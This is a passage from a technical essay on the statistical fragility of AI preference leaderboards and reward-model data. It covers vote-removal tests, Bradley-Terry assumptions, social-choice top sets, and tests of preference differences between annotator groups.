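The size of the lead helps to separate these explanations. Broderick and colleagues' formula implies that removing *m* votes can shift a gap by at most about √*m* standard errors. If two votes can reverse a lead, the lead is at most about 1.4 standard errors, which is less than the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. A lead that three votes can reverse is also not significant, because it is at most about 1.7 standard errors.

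In a second experiment, which gives a tighter estimate, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials. The leader stayed first in every trial on every dataset except the human-judged Chatbot Arena, where it stayed first in 77. Removing a random 1% typically moves a gap by a tenth of its standard error, so a leader that loses its place 23% of the time is ahead by only about 0.07 standard errors. Without other information, a lead that small implies about a 53% chance that the leader is better. The two previews were effectively tied, and a confidence-based top-choice set would have contained both.

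Basketball results contain no annotator errors, but removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes which team ranks first, because the best teams' records over the league's history are close together. A ranking that depends on a few comparisons is therefore not, by itself, evidence of label noise.

The two votes behind the Chatbot Arena change look odd. Both were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. (The paper is inconsistent about which preview originally led, but removing a model's losses can only raise its score, so this one must have started second.) One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred a short, unfinished answer from Vicuna-13b. Another asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B that consisted mostly of AI applications with no particular connection to C++. When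 the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the responses, it rated both of GPT-4's as clearly better. Broderick told MIT News that the users may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

These two votes may well be mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how common mistakes are. The procedure selects upsets because they have the most influence, so it would return odd-looking votes from almost any dataset. Careful voters will also produce some upsets, because even a model that wins 95% of the time loses one comparison in twenty, and some of the users who vote against it will have good reasons. The Bradley-Terry model does not use the text, so any other loss by the same preview to Vicuna-13b would have had the same influence. An auditor could estimate the error rate by rechecking a random sample of votes.

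Huang and colleagues ran a more useful test of the role of score gaps. After they deleted every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 further removals to change the leader instead of two. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it took 63. All the votes came from the same platform, so the main change was the leader's distance from its nearest rival. But 63 votes is still only about 0.1% of the original data, so closeness between the very top models isn't the only reason so few votes can change the leader.

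The same reasoning applies to MT-Bench, which Huang and colleagues think is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Their explanation is plausible, but MT-Bench also has only six models, and GPT-4 may have been much better than Claude-v1, its closest rival. To tell whether the annotators made the difference, we would need to compare pairs of models that are equally far apart in both datasets.

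### Results that survive a significance test

Near-ties don't fully explain the ranking's sensitivity, because removing a small share of votes can also change some statistically clear results. In Chatbot Arena's published ranking, a model shares first place unless another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own. Removing 29 votes was enough to bring a new model into the group sharing first place. In WebDev Arena, one model held first place alone, and it took the removal of 160 votes, or 1.5% of the total, to end that.

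Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter condition. They looked for changes that put the lower-ranked of two neighbouring models ahead, with its confidence interval entirely above the other's. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in Chatbot Arena, two removals reversed the order and 19 met the stricter condition. Across their datasets, meeting it took on average about 13 times as many changes as simply reversing the order.

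A confidence interval loses its usual meaning once someone has chosen which data to leave out, so the second result is less alarming than it sounds. Broderick and colleagues give an example from a trial of small loans to about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profits was −$4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88, so the trial had found no clear effect. Removing one household made the estimate positive. Removing 15 raised it to $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which would normally be clear evidence that the loans worked. It isn't here, because the analysts picked the 15 households to produce that result. The example shows how much a few households could matter, just as the 19 votes in Chatbot Arena show how much a few votes could matter.

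### Using score gaps to look for poor data

To check whether a ranking is more fragile than expected from its score gaps, an auditor can use the fitted Bradley-Terry scores to simulate new votes for the same pairings, then run the removal check on each simulated dataset. The simulated voters follow the model exactly, so any fragility comes from the gaps and the number of votes. If first place changes after about two removals in both the simulated and the real data, those two factors are enough to explain the real result. If it usually takes 50 removals to change first place in the simulations but only five in the real data, the fragility has another cause, such as a batch of careless votes or a group of users with different tastes.

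When the leading models are closely related, the fitted gaps between them should be checked against direct votes. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that Arena votes between versions of one model are 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. The scores can therefore understate the gap between two versions, although this would hardly matter when the gap is close to zero, as it is between the GPT-4 previews.

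The simulation cannot distinguish a close match from a larger gap that label noise has shrunk. Suppose 70% of careful voters prefer A to B, but half of all voters guess. A then wins only 60% of the votes. In 1,000 votes, A's lead falls from 400 to 200, and so does the number of A's votes the auditor would have to remove to erase it. A simulation based on the 60–40 result would reproduce this fragility, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that A and B were closely matched.

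To rule this out, the auditor needs better votes on the same responses, for example from annotators who have time to read them properly. If the gap widens, guessing was hiding a real difference. If it stays near zero, better labelling won't settle which model is first. The new annotators should otherwise resemble the original voters, because experts may want different things from an answer, and their preferences could also widen the gap. Retesting the original voters can also help.

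Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, improving annotation quality and using prompts that better distinguish the models. The first two could reduce noise, but changing the prompts can make a ranking more stable by changing what it measures. If a platform dropped prompts about poetry because people disagree about poems, its ranking would depend more on tasks such as mathematics, where the models may differ more.

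### What a comparable test on a reward model would require

None of these results shows that a few comparisons can change what a reward model learns. As the first section explained, a leaderboard can be unstable even when its votes are useful for training a reward model. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who was not involved in the research, told MIT News that seeing how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model might inspire better ways of collecting them, but the leaderboard experiments don't measure changes to fine-tuned models.

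The obvious conclusion to test on a leaderboard is which model ranks first. For a reward model, the auditor has to choose a conclusion, such as how accurately the model predicts held-out choices, which of several responses to a prompt it scores highest, or whether it scores longer responses higher on average. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each training comparison affects a reward model's loss on a chosen validation set. For instance, a validation set that favours concise responses can help the auditor find the training comparisons that teach a bias towards length. The results depend on the validation set, since a comparison that increases the loss on one set may reduce it on another.

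The computation is also much harder for reward models, because retraining one adjusts a vast number of parameters, while refitting a leaderboard estimates only a few dozen scores. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) used approximate influence estimates to filter noisy comparisons from training data and reports promising results, but the method required so much computation that the experiments covered only one small dataset. The filtering was also meant to improve the reward model, whereas a stability test removes comparisons to check whether a conclusion still holds.

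Retraining would confirm a reported change, as it does for leaderboards, but two training runs on identical data can produce somewhat different reward models because of random choices made during training. An auditor would therefore have to train several models on the full data, several without the most influential comparisons, and several without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. If removing the most influential comparisons changed the conclusion no more than rerunning the training did, the test would have found no evidence that the conclusion depends on them.

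Removing whole annotators as well as single comparisons would make sense, because a prolific annotator with a consistent habit could account for much of what the model learns about length or tone. Removing annotators also takes far fewer training runs than removing comparisons one at a time. If 20 people supplied most of the labels, an auditor could retrain the model once without each of them.

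## Checking whether one ranking can represent all annotators

A ranking can stay the same after many votes are removed and still misrepresent a large share of the people who voted. If 60% of annotators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, a big enough sample will rank short answers first with narrow confidence intervals, and removing a handful of votes won't change the order. Comparing groups of annotators could reveal such a split, but many preference datasets don't record annotators' groups. Without that information, an auditor has to look for conflict in the votes.

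### Testing the one-score assumption

A Bradley-Terry model puts all items on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example. One third of people rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Two thirds then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores can match all three majorities.

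An auditor searches for cycles by finding the majority choice for every pair and then checking every set of three items. Noise also produces cycles, as the random baseline for the designers' rankings showed, so each of the three majorities should be statistically clear. For an observed split of 67–33, that takes about 25 votes per pair at the one-sided 5% level. The threshold has to be stricter when the auditor searches many sets. For example, 64 models form 41,664 sets of three. Xiao and colleagues also cite a result that, with only three annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A single cycle in a large dataset is therefore a serious concern only if it is statistically clear and involves the leading items.

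Votes can also contradict the one-score assumption without forming a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, both odds are 1.5. The model multiplies them and predicts that A beats C with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 60% of the time, the order is still A, B, C, but no three scores fit all three results.

Bakshi and colleagues tested this product rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. The rule is part of Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Votes between models from different developers followed the rule closely, but votes between related models were more one-sided than the models' scores implied.

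| Relationship between the two models | How much larger the log-odds are than the scores imply | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 times | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 times | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 times | 1.01 to 1.19 |

For example, the larger Llama 3 model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against the same other models. A smaller release with newer models showed the same pattern, with multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Correcting the scores for these relationships moved no model more than three places, so the failure affects predicted win rates much more than the order of the models.

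Disagreement between voters could produce this pattern. For example, two versions of a model might share a chatty style that half of voters like and half dislike. Relative to a rival model, the style raises both versions' scores by 2 among voters who like it and lowers them by 2 among those who don't. Apart from style, the new version scores 0.3 above the rival and the old version 0.3 below. The new version then beats the rival 53% of the time and the old version beats it 47% of the time. These rates imply that the new version should beat the old one 56% of the time. But when voters compare the two versions directly, their shared style cancels out, and the new version wins 65% of the time.

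Bakshi and colleagues could not distinguish this explanation from one that involves no disagreement. Voters may find it easier to see which of two answers is better when the answers are nearly identical. The mix of prompts may also matter. In an experiment with AI judges, adding a near-copy of an answer drew choices mostly from the original when the researchers pooled the prompts. Within individual prompts, the average effect was about a third as large and could have been zero.

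So it is uncertain whether the failure carries over to reward models, which score a response to a particular prompt. In OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied, but the researchers did not find this effect when they looked only at the training portion.

Data can pass both tests even when two large groups have opposite preferences. The split population from the section on datasets passes because half the people reverse the other half's ranking, which makes every vote 50–50. The tests can therefore show that one score per item is too simple, but not that people agree.

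### What a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the assumption fails

When the votes contain a cycle, fitting software still returns a score for every item. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that these are the scores whose predictions come closest to the true vote shares. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

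The weighting means that whoever chooses the comparisons can affect the ranking. In the three-way cycle above, equal numbers of votes on each pair give all three responses the same score. If annotators instead compare 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 900 times each, but 3 with 1 only 100 times, the best fit puts 1 ahead of 2 by 0.5 and 2 ahead of 3 by 0.5. It predicts that 1 beats 3 in 73% of comparisons, but 1 loses two thirds of them. If the rarely compared pair had been 1 and 2, response 2 would have come first. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would make the scores more precise but would not correct them.

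Even when majority preferences contain no cycle, a Bradley-Terry model can give the top rank to an item that loses to another by majority vote. Suppose each pair gets 100 votes, and A beats B by 51–49, A beats C by 51–49 and B beats C by 90–10. A majority prefers A to each rival, but the model ranks B first because of its large win over C. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry order follows total wins, and B has 139 to A's 102.

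An item's total wins reflect how large its victories are, while majority comparisons count only which item won each pair. An auditor should check whether the two methods give the same leader. If they don't, the auditor can't tell from the votes alone which leader is better, because that depends on the goal.

Pukdee and colleagues also find that one score per item always works if the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently for each prompt, because the resulting preferences then fit the Bradley-Terry model. Developers can arrange this by pairing responses from a "good" generator with responses from a "bad" one. Such synthetic pairs would pass the test however much people disagreed, so an auditor should test human choices separately.

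### Top-choice sets that come from conflict

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has several ways to define the top item without fitting scores. The simplest is the Condorcet winner, an item that beats every other item in a head-to-head majority vote. A is the Condorcet winner in the last example, but the three-way cycle has none.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside the group. In the cycle, it contains all three responses. If a fourth response lost to all three, the Smith set would exclude it.

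The bipartisan set is often smaller because it also uses the size of each majority. To find it, one calculates a maximal lottery, which assigns each item a probability so that no single item would beat a random draw from the lottery more than half the time. If *M_ij* is the share of people who prefer *i* to *j* minus the share who prefer *j* to *i*, the probabilities *p* must satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij}\ge 0 \quad\text{for every item } j$$

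The bipartisan set contains every item with a positive probability in at least one such lottery. In the three-way cycle, the lottery gives each response a one-third chance, like the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors. A fourth response that loses to 1 and 2 by 80–20 but beats 3 by 55–45 would belong to the Smith set because it beats one of the set's members. But it wouldn't be in the bipartisan set, because it would lose to a random draw from the other three about 68% of the time.

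| Set | Items it contains | Why several items can remain | What more votes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence set | Every item the data can't rule out as best | Too little data, or an exact tie | Shrink it, unless the best items are exactly tied |
| Smith set | The smallest group that beats everything outside it | Majorities that form a cycle, or ties | Estimate it more accurately |
| Bipartisan set | Items used in a maximal lottery | Majorities that form a cycle, or ties | Estimate it more accurately |

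More votes bring each recorded share closer to the population's true share, so they don't remove a conflict that exists in the population. If two thirds of people prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3 and two thirds prefer 3 to 1, a million votes will show the same cycle as a thousand. A small sample can still give the wrong Smith set when a majority is narrow, so an auditor should recalculate the set on resampled votes and report how often its membership changes.

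Confusing the two kinds of set can produce odd results. The direct-vote method builds a confidence set by dropping any item that another clearly beats. If three items form a cycle and there are plenty of votes, each is clearly beaten by another, so the confidence set is empty. A Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of votes would keep all three, as though they were equally good. An empty set is therefore a sign that the problem is conflicting preferences rather than too little data.

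None of the three social-choice definitions protects a minority that is always outvoted. When 60% of people choose short answers and 40% choose long ones, the short answer is the Condorcet winner, so it is also the only member of the Smith set and the bipartisan set.

### Limiting how many people a ranking overrules

Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, expose disagreement by limiting how much of it a ranking can override. Their method sorts items into tiers and does not order items within a tier. It places one item in a higher tier than another only if the share of people who don't prefer the higher item is at most *τ*, a chosen limit.

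In one example, five people compare four items, A, B, C and D. All five prefer both A and B to both C and D. Four prefer A to B, and the group splits three to two over C and D.

| People the ranking may overrule on any pair | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A and B together, above C and D together |
| One | A first, B second, C and D together |
| Two | A full order of all four |

The tiers show that the claim about A and B has much more support than the claim about C and D, whereas a conventional ranking would show only the full order.

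The algorithm draws an arrow from *i* to *j* whenever the share of people who prefer *i* to *j* or see no difference exceeds *τ*. The ranking then cannot put *j* above *i*, because too many people would object. If arrows lead from one item to another and back, directly or through other items, the two must share a tier. The remaining arrows determine the order of the tiers. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that this gives the ranking with the most comparisons for a given *τ*. If a majority prefers one item to all the others, that item will be alone in the top tier once *τ* is close enough to 50%.

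Two items can share a tier even when nobody disagrees about them. If one person ranks three items A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B, both prefer A to B. But C can't go above, below or between A and B without overruling someone, so with *τ* at zero all three end up in one tier. An auditor should check the votes on a pair before concluding that people disagree about it, even though the paper describes a shared tier as direct evidence of conflict.

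Kadekodi and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, none of which concerns AI responses. The table shows the most detailed ranking that never contradicts a majority preference.

| Dataset | Voters | Items | Tiers | Items in top tier | Pairs left unordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 100 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 28.6% |
| *Survivor* (television series) | 6 | 39 | 5 | 1 | 42.5% |
| US law schools | 5 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 4.2% |
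| Computer science departments | 5 | 175 | 3 | 1 | 95.5% |
| Sushi | 5,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0% |

Only the sushi dataset produced a full order, and it required a *τ* of 0.48, meaning that at least one comparison overruled nearly half the voters. When no voters were overruled, the method could not rank any of the ten types of sushi above another. The law school votes never established whether Stanford or Yale ranked higher, although each conventional method placed one above the other.

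When the researchers dropped or reversed 10% of the individual preferences, no comparison in the selective rankings reversed on any dataset. Conventional methods usually reversed a few per cent of their comparisons, and 46% in the worst case. But the test favours selective rankings. It doesn't count two tiers merging as a reversal, so a method that put everything in one tier would get a perfect score.

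Their last experiment, which is closer to reward modelling, used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people labelled 350 chatbot conversations as toxic, benign or unsure. The researchers combined the labels of five people, trained a small model on the combined labels and compared its predictions with the labels of the other 118. They measured error by giving equal weight to missed toxic conversations and false alarms. The model's average error was 39.9%, compared with 44.5% for a model trained on labels combined by the Borda count, a conventional voting rule. Its error was 40% or less for about 60% of the held-out people, compared with about 20% under Borda or majority voting.

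Guessing would give an error of 50%, so none of these models predicted individual opinions well. Selective aggregation also gave the model several levels of toxicity to learn from, while majority voting gave it only two. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put majority voting at a disadvantage. The improvement may therefore have come from the finer labels rather than from leaving disputed comparisons unsettled.

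The method's main weakness for preference data is that it counts every missing answer as a possible objection. Later answers therefore cannot reverse a comparison, but the method needs nearly complete data. With dozens of models and fewer than three votes per user, Chatbot Arena is missing over 99% of the possible answers, so the method would put every model in a single tier. It is better suited to datasets like *TASTE*, where five designers each ranked the same four images. For each prompt, an auditor could report which images all five preferred to the rest.

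### When the winner depends on who votes

Maximal lotteries require only a vote share for each pair of items, so each person doesn't have to judge every item. But they can be very sensitive to the mix of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example of three models and two language groups.

English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, 1 to 3, and 2 to 3, each by a margin of 0.6, which is a vote of 80–20. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer 3 to 1 by 0.6, which creates a cycle. If a share *α* of voters speak English, the pooled margins for 1 over 2 and for 2 over 3 are still 0.6. The margin for 1 over 3 is

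$$0.6\alpha-0.6(1-\alpha)=0.6(2\alpha-1)$$

When *α* is above 50%, model 1 beats both other models, so the bipartisan set is {1}. When *α* is 40%, model 3 beats model 1 by 0.12 and the pooled votes form a cycle. In a three-way cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The probabilities for models 1, 2 and 3 are therefore proportional to 0.6, 0.12 and 0.6, or about 0.45, 0.09 and 0.45. Because these are all positive, the bipartisan set contains all three models.

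The change is abrupt. At 51% English speakers, the lottery always picks model 1, and at 49% it picks models 1 and 3 almost equally often, even though nobody's preferences have changed. An auditor who knew only the pooled votes might attribute the difference between two such samples to noise.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result across a range of voter mixes. If we allow every mix of English and Spanish speakers, the robust lottery picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. Its win rate never falls below 40% in either group against any model. Always picking model 1 would win only 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers, and the win rate of the lottery for a population with 40% English speakers could fall to 34%. The robust lottery never picks model 3, because English speakers dislike it and model 2 beats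 it in both groups.

The setting *ρ* controls how much of the voter mix may shift. At zero, the method gives the ordinary maximal lottery, and at one it guards against every possible mix. The researchers derive a value that allows for sampling error in the estimated group shares. For four groups and 100,000 votes, their formula gives about 1.5% at 95% confidence. Sampling error in a dataset of that size can't justify a much larger value, so choosing one is a decision about how strongly to protect small groups.

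They applied the method to recent public votes from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. The data didn't identify groups of users, so they grouped votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery for four language groups spread its weight across Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, more robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The average gap between training and test win rates fell from about 6 percentage points to 2.

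The researchers also calculated how often two randomly chosen language groups preferred different models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the rate was 42% to 47%, usually because English prompts gave a different winner from prompts in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. These five pairs don't show how often language groups have different winners overall. The measure also counts different winners however narrow the margin, and small groups would produce some by chance.

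Prompt language is also an imperfect substitute for a group of people. A model may win more votes on Polish prompts because it writes better Polish, even if English and Polish speakers want the same things from an answer. The result is good evidence that one pooled winner can serve some users worse than others, but weaker evidence that those users have different values.

### Finding factions that pairwise votes hide

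Both the ordinary lottery and the Bradley-Terry model use only pairwise totals, so neither can detect a faction whose preferences those totals conceal. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that rank six models, *a* to *f*, differently but have the same pairwise totals. In one population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In the other, ten rankings are equally common, and all of them put *a*, *b* or *c* first and *f* fourth.

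For every pair of models, 60% of people in both populations prefer the alphabetically earlier one, so the product rule fails in the same way and the Bradley-Terry ranking is alphabetical. But in the first population, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least, while in the second they include each person's favourite.

Local stability distinguishes the two populations. A top-*k* list is locally stable if, for each model outside it, at most 1/*k* of people prefer that model to everything on the list. With three models on the list, the limit is a third. In the first population, 40% prefer *f* to *a*, *b* and *c*, so the list fails. In the second, nobody prefers an excluded model to all three, so the list passes. In the first population, a ranking that began with *a* and then *f* would pass for every *k*, because the top two would include everyone's favourite.

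The test requires several answers from the same person, because the auditor has to know whether the people who prefer *f* to *a* also prefer it to *b* and *c*. Haghtalab and colleagues' method for building stable lists has each user answer a number of questions roughly proportional to *k*, and chooses later questions based on earlier answers. This method can't be run on existing Arena votes.

They therefore simulated users from about 136,000 LMArena votes. They fitted a separate ranking of the top 20 models for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then drew users whose preferences varied around one of these rankings. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and top five. With moderate variation, it failed only for the top five. With a lot of variation, there were no longer any large groups with similar preferences,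 so it always passed, while the new methods passed at every level of variation.

A failure for the top five means that more than a fifth of simulated users preferred one particular excluded model to everything on the list. This doesn't show that more than a fifth of real users would, because the simulation assumes that each user has only one kind of prompt and always answers consistently. A real person may ask for both code and poems.

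The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the simulated results. It limits the share of dissatisfied users to roughly 16/*k* for a single list of *k* models, which is no restriction when the list has 16 models or fewer. The evidence for using the method on short lists therefore comes from the simulations.

### Whether training needs a single target

A developer could object that these sets are of little use for training, because a reward model has to give each response one score. Xiao and colleagues offer some support for this view by proving that, when each pair has only one label, a reward model gives the highest score to a response that wins all its recorded comparisons, even if the other responses form cycles. When pairs have several labels, replacing each pair's labels with the majority choice has the same effect, because the reward model then effectively ranks responses by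 how many others they beat.

With one label per pair, the recorded winner may not be the response most people prefer. If 51% of people prefer a response to each of three rivals, and a different person labels each pair, that response wins all three comparisons only 13% of the time. Majority labels are more reliable, but they record a 51–49 split the same way as a unanimous vote. Xiao and colleagues find that standard RLHF fails a criterion they call group preference matching, which requires fairness between subgroups when preferences may be cyclic.

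A single target is still reasonable in many cases. In *TASTE*, majority preferences formed a cycle on at most 15% of prompts for any criterion, so on the rest one image beat all three others. A lottery also doesn't necessarily please more people. If half of users want short answers and half want long ones, choosing the length at random satisfies each user half the time. Always giving short answers would satisfy as many users on average, though the random choice is arguably fairer.

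When *k* is 1, the limit is 100% of people, so any single response passes the local stability test. The test becomes informative when a developer can offer two response styles or two assistants. In the alphabetical example, a Bradley-Terry ranking would suggest *b* as the second option, which adds little because the 60% already have *a* and the other 40% rank *b* second to last. The local stability test favors *f* instead.

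The objection is therefore strongest when the assistant must give every user the same answer. If it can ask what the user wants or adapt to their earlier choices, developers can use the conflict in the votes to see where doing so would help most. Keeping each annotator's choices takes little effort and lets a developer decide later whether to reduce them to one score per response, which matters because the disagreement can't be recovered from the scores.

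## Comparing preferences between groups and communities

When a dataset records who its annotators are, an auditor can look for conflict between known groups instead of inferring it from patterns in the votes. Suppose two groups of equal size compare responses X and Y, and X is preferred by 80% of the first group and 30% of the second. The pooled vote is 55% for X, and two people picked at random agree only 50.5% of the time, so the result looks like noise.

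Suppose 80% of one group prefers answer X, and 70% of another group of the same size prefers answer Y. A developer who gave everyone X would satisfy 55% of people, while one who gave each group its majority's choice would satisfy 75%. The gain comes from the two majorities preferring different answers. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second preferred X, the groups' preferences would still differ, but X would be the better choice for both.

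Even with separate answers for each group, a quarter of people get the response they didn't choose. A group comparison can't show whether these people hold a stable minority view or answered carelessly, so an auditor still needs to retest them.

### Disagreement between groups and within them

A comparison between two groups is most convincing when members of both judge the same pairs, with the same instructions and with the responses in random order. Otherwise, the groups' judgments may differ because they were asked different questions, even if their preferences are the same.

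The auditor then compares agreement within each group with agreement between them. In the example, two members of the first group agree 68% of the time, two members of the second agree 58% of the time, and a pair with one member from each group agrees 38% of the time. If both groups came from the same population, the three rates would differ only by chance.

Shuffling the group labels shows how large a difference chance can produce. Suppose ten people from each group judge the pair, and X gets eight votes from the first group and three from the second. Of the 184,756 ways to divide these 20 people into two groups of ten, 7.0% give a gap of at least five votes in either direction. So ten people per group are not quite enough to rule out luck at the usual 5% level. With 20 people per group and the same voting percentages, the figure falls to 0.4%. Larger datasets allow too many divisions to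 list, so the auditor shuffles the labels at random several thousand times.

The shuffle has to keep each annotator's answers together. Suppose we draw two groups of ten annotators from the same population, and each annotator judges 100 pairs in which one response is longer. On average, people choose the longer response half the time, but individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The gap between the groups' averages will have a standard deviation of about 9 points because of who ended up in which group. Shuffling the 2,000 votes separately would put that standard deviation at only about 2 points, and the test would give a false positive more than 60% of the time.

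In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) built a procedure of this kind and applied it to two datasets in which different groups rated the same texts. They measured agreement within a group using Krippendorff's alpha and agreement with outsiders using a corresponding statistic, then divided the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To test the ratio, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles and left their ratings unchanged.

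Testing many groups can also produce false positives. If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 groups that don't differ, at least one will look significant at the 5% level 64% of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues marked which results survived the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The correction sorts the *m* results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most 5% × its position / *m*, and accepts that result and all those before it. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%. It is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

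They used the safety ratings of 104 people from DICES, one of their datasets, which the previous section describes. No age group or gender stood out. Among the combinations of race and gender, only the ratio for white men remained significant after the correction. White men had an alpha of 0.218 with each other and 0.173 with other raters, which the researchers attribute to white men's strong tendency to call conversations safe.

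In the other dataset, D3, about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were, and region mattered more. North Americans, Western Europeans and people from sub-Saharan Africa each agreed significantly more among themselves than with outsiders. But the North Americans' alpha was 0.143 among themselves and 0.110 with everyone else. Both values are close to zero, so most of the disagreement was between people from the same region. Both datasets concern safety or offensiveness, and people may divide differently over which of two answers is more helpful.

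A ratio of this kind can mislead when groups have opposite preferences. In the 80–30 example, if X appears on the left half the time, agreement corrected for chance is 0.36 within the first group and −0.24 between the groups. The ratio is −1.5, and a value below 1 would suggest that people agree more with outsiders. The difference is 0.60, which correctly shows a large gap, so it is safer to test the difference by shuffling labels.

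### Testing whether groups rank items alike

Agreement rates don't show which items two groups disagree about, or whether the disagreement changes their order. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test of whether two groups have the same vote shares on every pair of items. It doesn't assume that a Bradley-Terry model, or any other ranking model, fits the votes. Suppose each group casts *k* votes on a pair, and the first item gets *a* votes from one group and *b* from the other. The pair then contributes

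$$\frac{a(a-1)+b(b-1)}{2(k-1)}-\frac{ab}{k}$$

to a total over all pairs. If the true vote shares are *p* and *q*, the average contribution is *k*(*p* − *q*)²/2, which is zero when the groups agree and positive when they don't.

With two votes per group, the formula becomes a count. A pair adds 1 if each group is unanimous but they choose opposite items, subtracts one half if both groups are split, and otherwise adds nothing. The subtraction allows for noise. If people in both groups are unsure, some pairs will produce unanimous but opposite votes by luck, and twice as many will produce two split groups.

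The test needs at least two votes per pair from each group. Rastogi and colleagues prove that no test can work with one vote each unless it assumes something about the preferences. Two groups that choose at random would match half the time, but so would two groups with firm, unrelated preferences, and a test can't distinguish these cases from single votes. Above the two-vote minimum, the number of votes per pair needed to detect a given average difference falls as the list of items grows, because a longer list has more pairs on which small differences can add up.

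To decide how large a total must be to be significant, Rastogi and colleagues shuffle the votes on each pair between the groups. This is valid if the votes are independent, but when annotators judge many pairs, the auditor should shuffle the annotators instead, keeping each person's votes together.

Their test found that preferences for types of sushi differed by age, gender and region. It found no difference in the relative performance of football teams between two consecutive seasons in four European leagues. It also found that people's direct comparisons differed from comparisons inferred from their ratings. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare one group's ratings with another group's choices, because the method of asking could itself cause a difference.

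Groups can differ on vote shares and still rank the items in the same order. Fan and colleagues test for differences in rank, using the rank intervals described earlier. The auditor builds an interval for an item's rank in each group, for example at the 97.5% level, so that both are correct with at least 95% confidence. If the intervals are 1 to 2 and 4 to 5, the item's true rank differs between the groups unless an interval is wrong. If they are 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, they overlap and the test finds no difference, but this is only weak evidence that the groups agree.

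The same reasoning works for the top *K* items. If both groups had the same top five, both screening sets would have to contain all five, so an overlap of fewer than five items is evidence that the top fives differ. The groups have to judge the same items but can judge different pairs. However, if the items are AI models and the groups asked them different questions, a difference in rank could come from the questions.

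### Experts and crowdworkers on the same responses

MultiPref had two crowdworkers and two experts judge each pair, which is just enough for the test above. Its creators stated that they had assumed no variation between annotators within each group. Jha checked this assumption and found that the two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting ties as a separate answer.

On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If we also count cases where only one group called a tie, their answers differed on 23.6% of the pairs. Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous pairs are probably easier to judge.

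However, two samples from a single group would also contradict each other sometimes. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical preferences, and each person picks the more popular response 80% of the time. Two people will both pick it 64% of the time and both reject it 4% of the time. When two experts agree with each other and two crowdworkers do too, the two groups will choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Noise alone could therefore produce a figure like 9.2%. A fair baseline would compare two crowdworkers with two others on each pair of responses. Jha has no such baseline, so the figure shows that a small group's unanimous label is unreliable, but not that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

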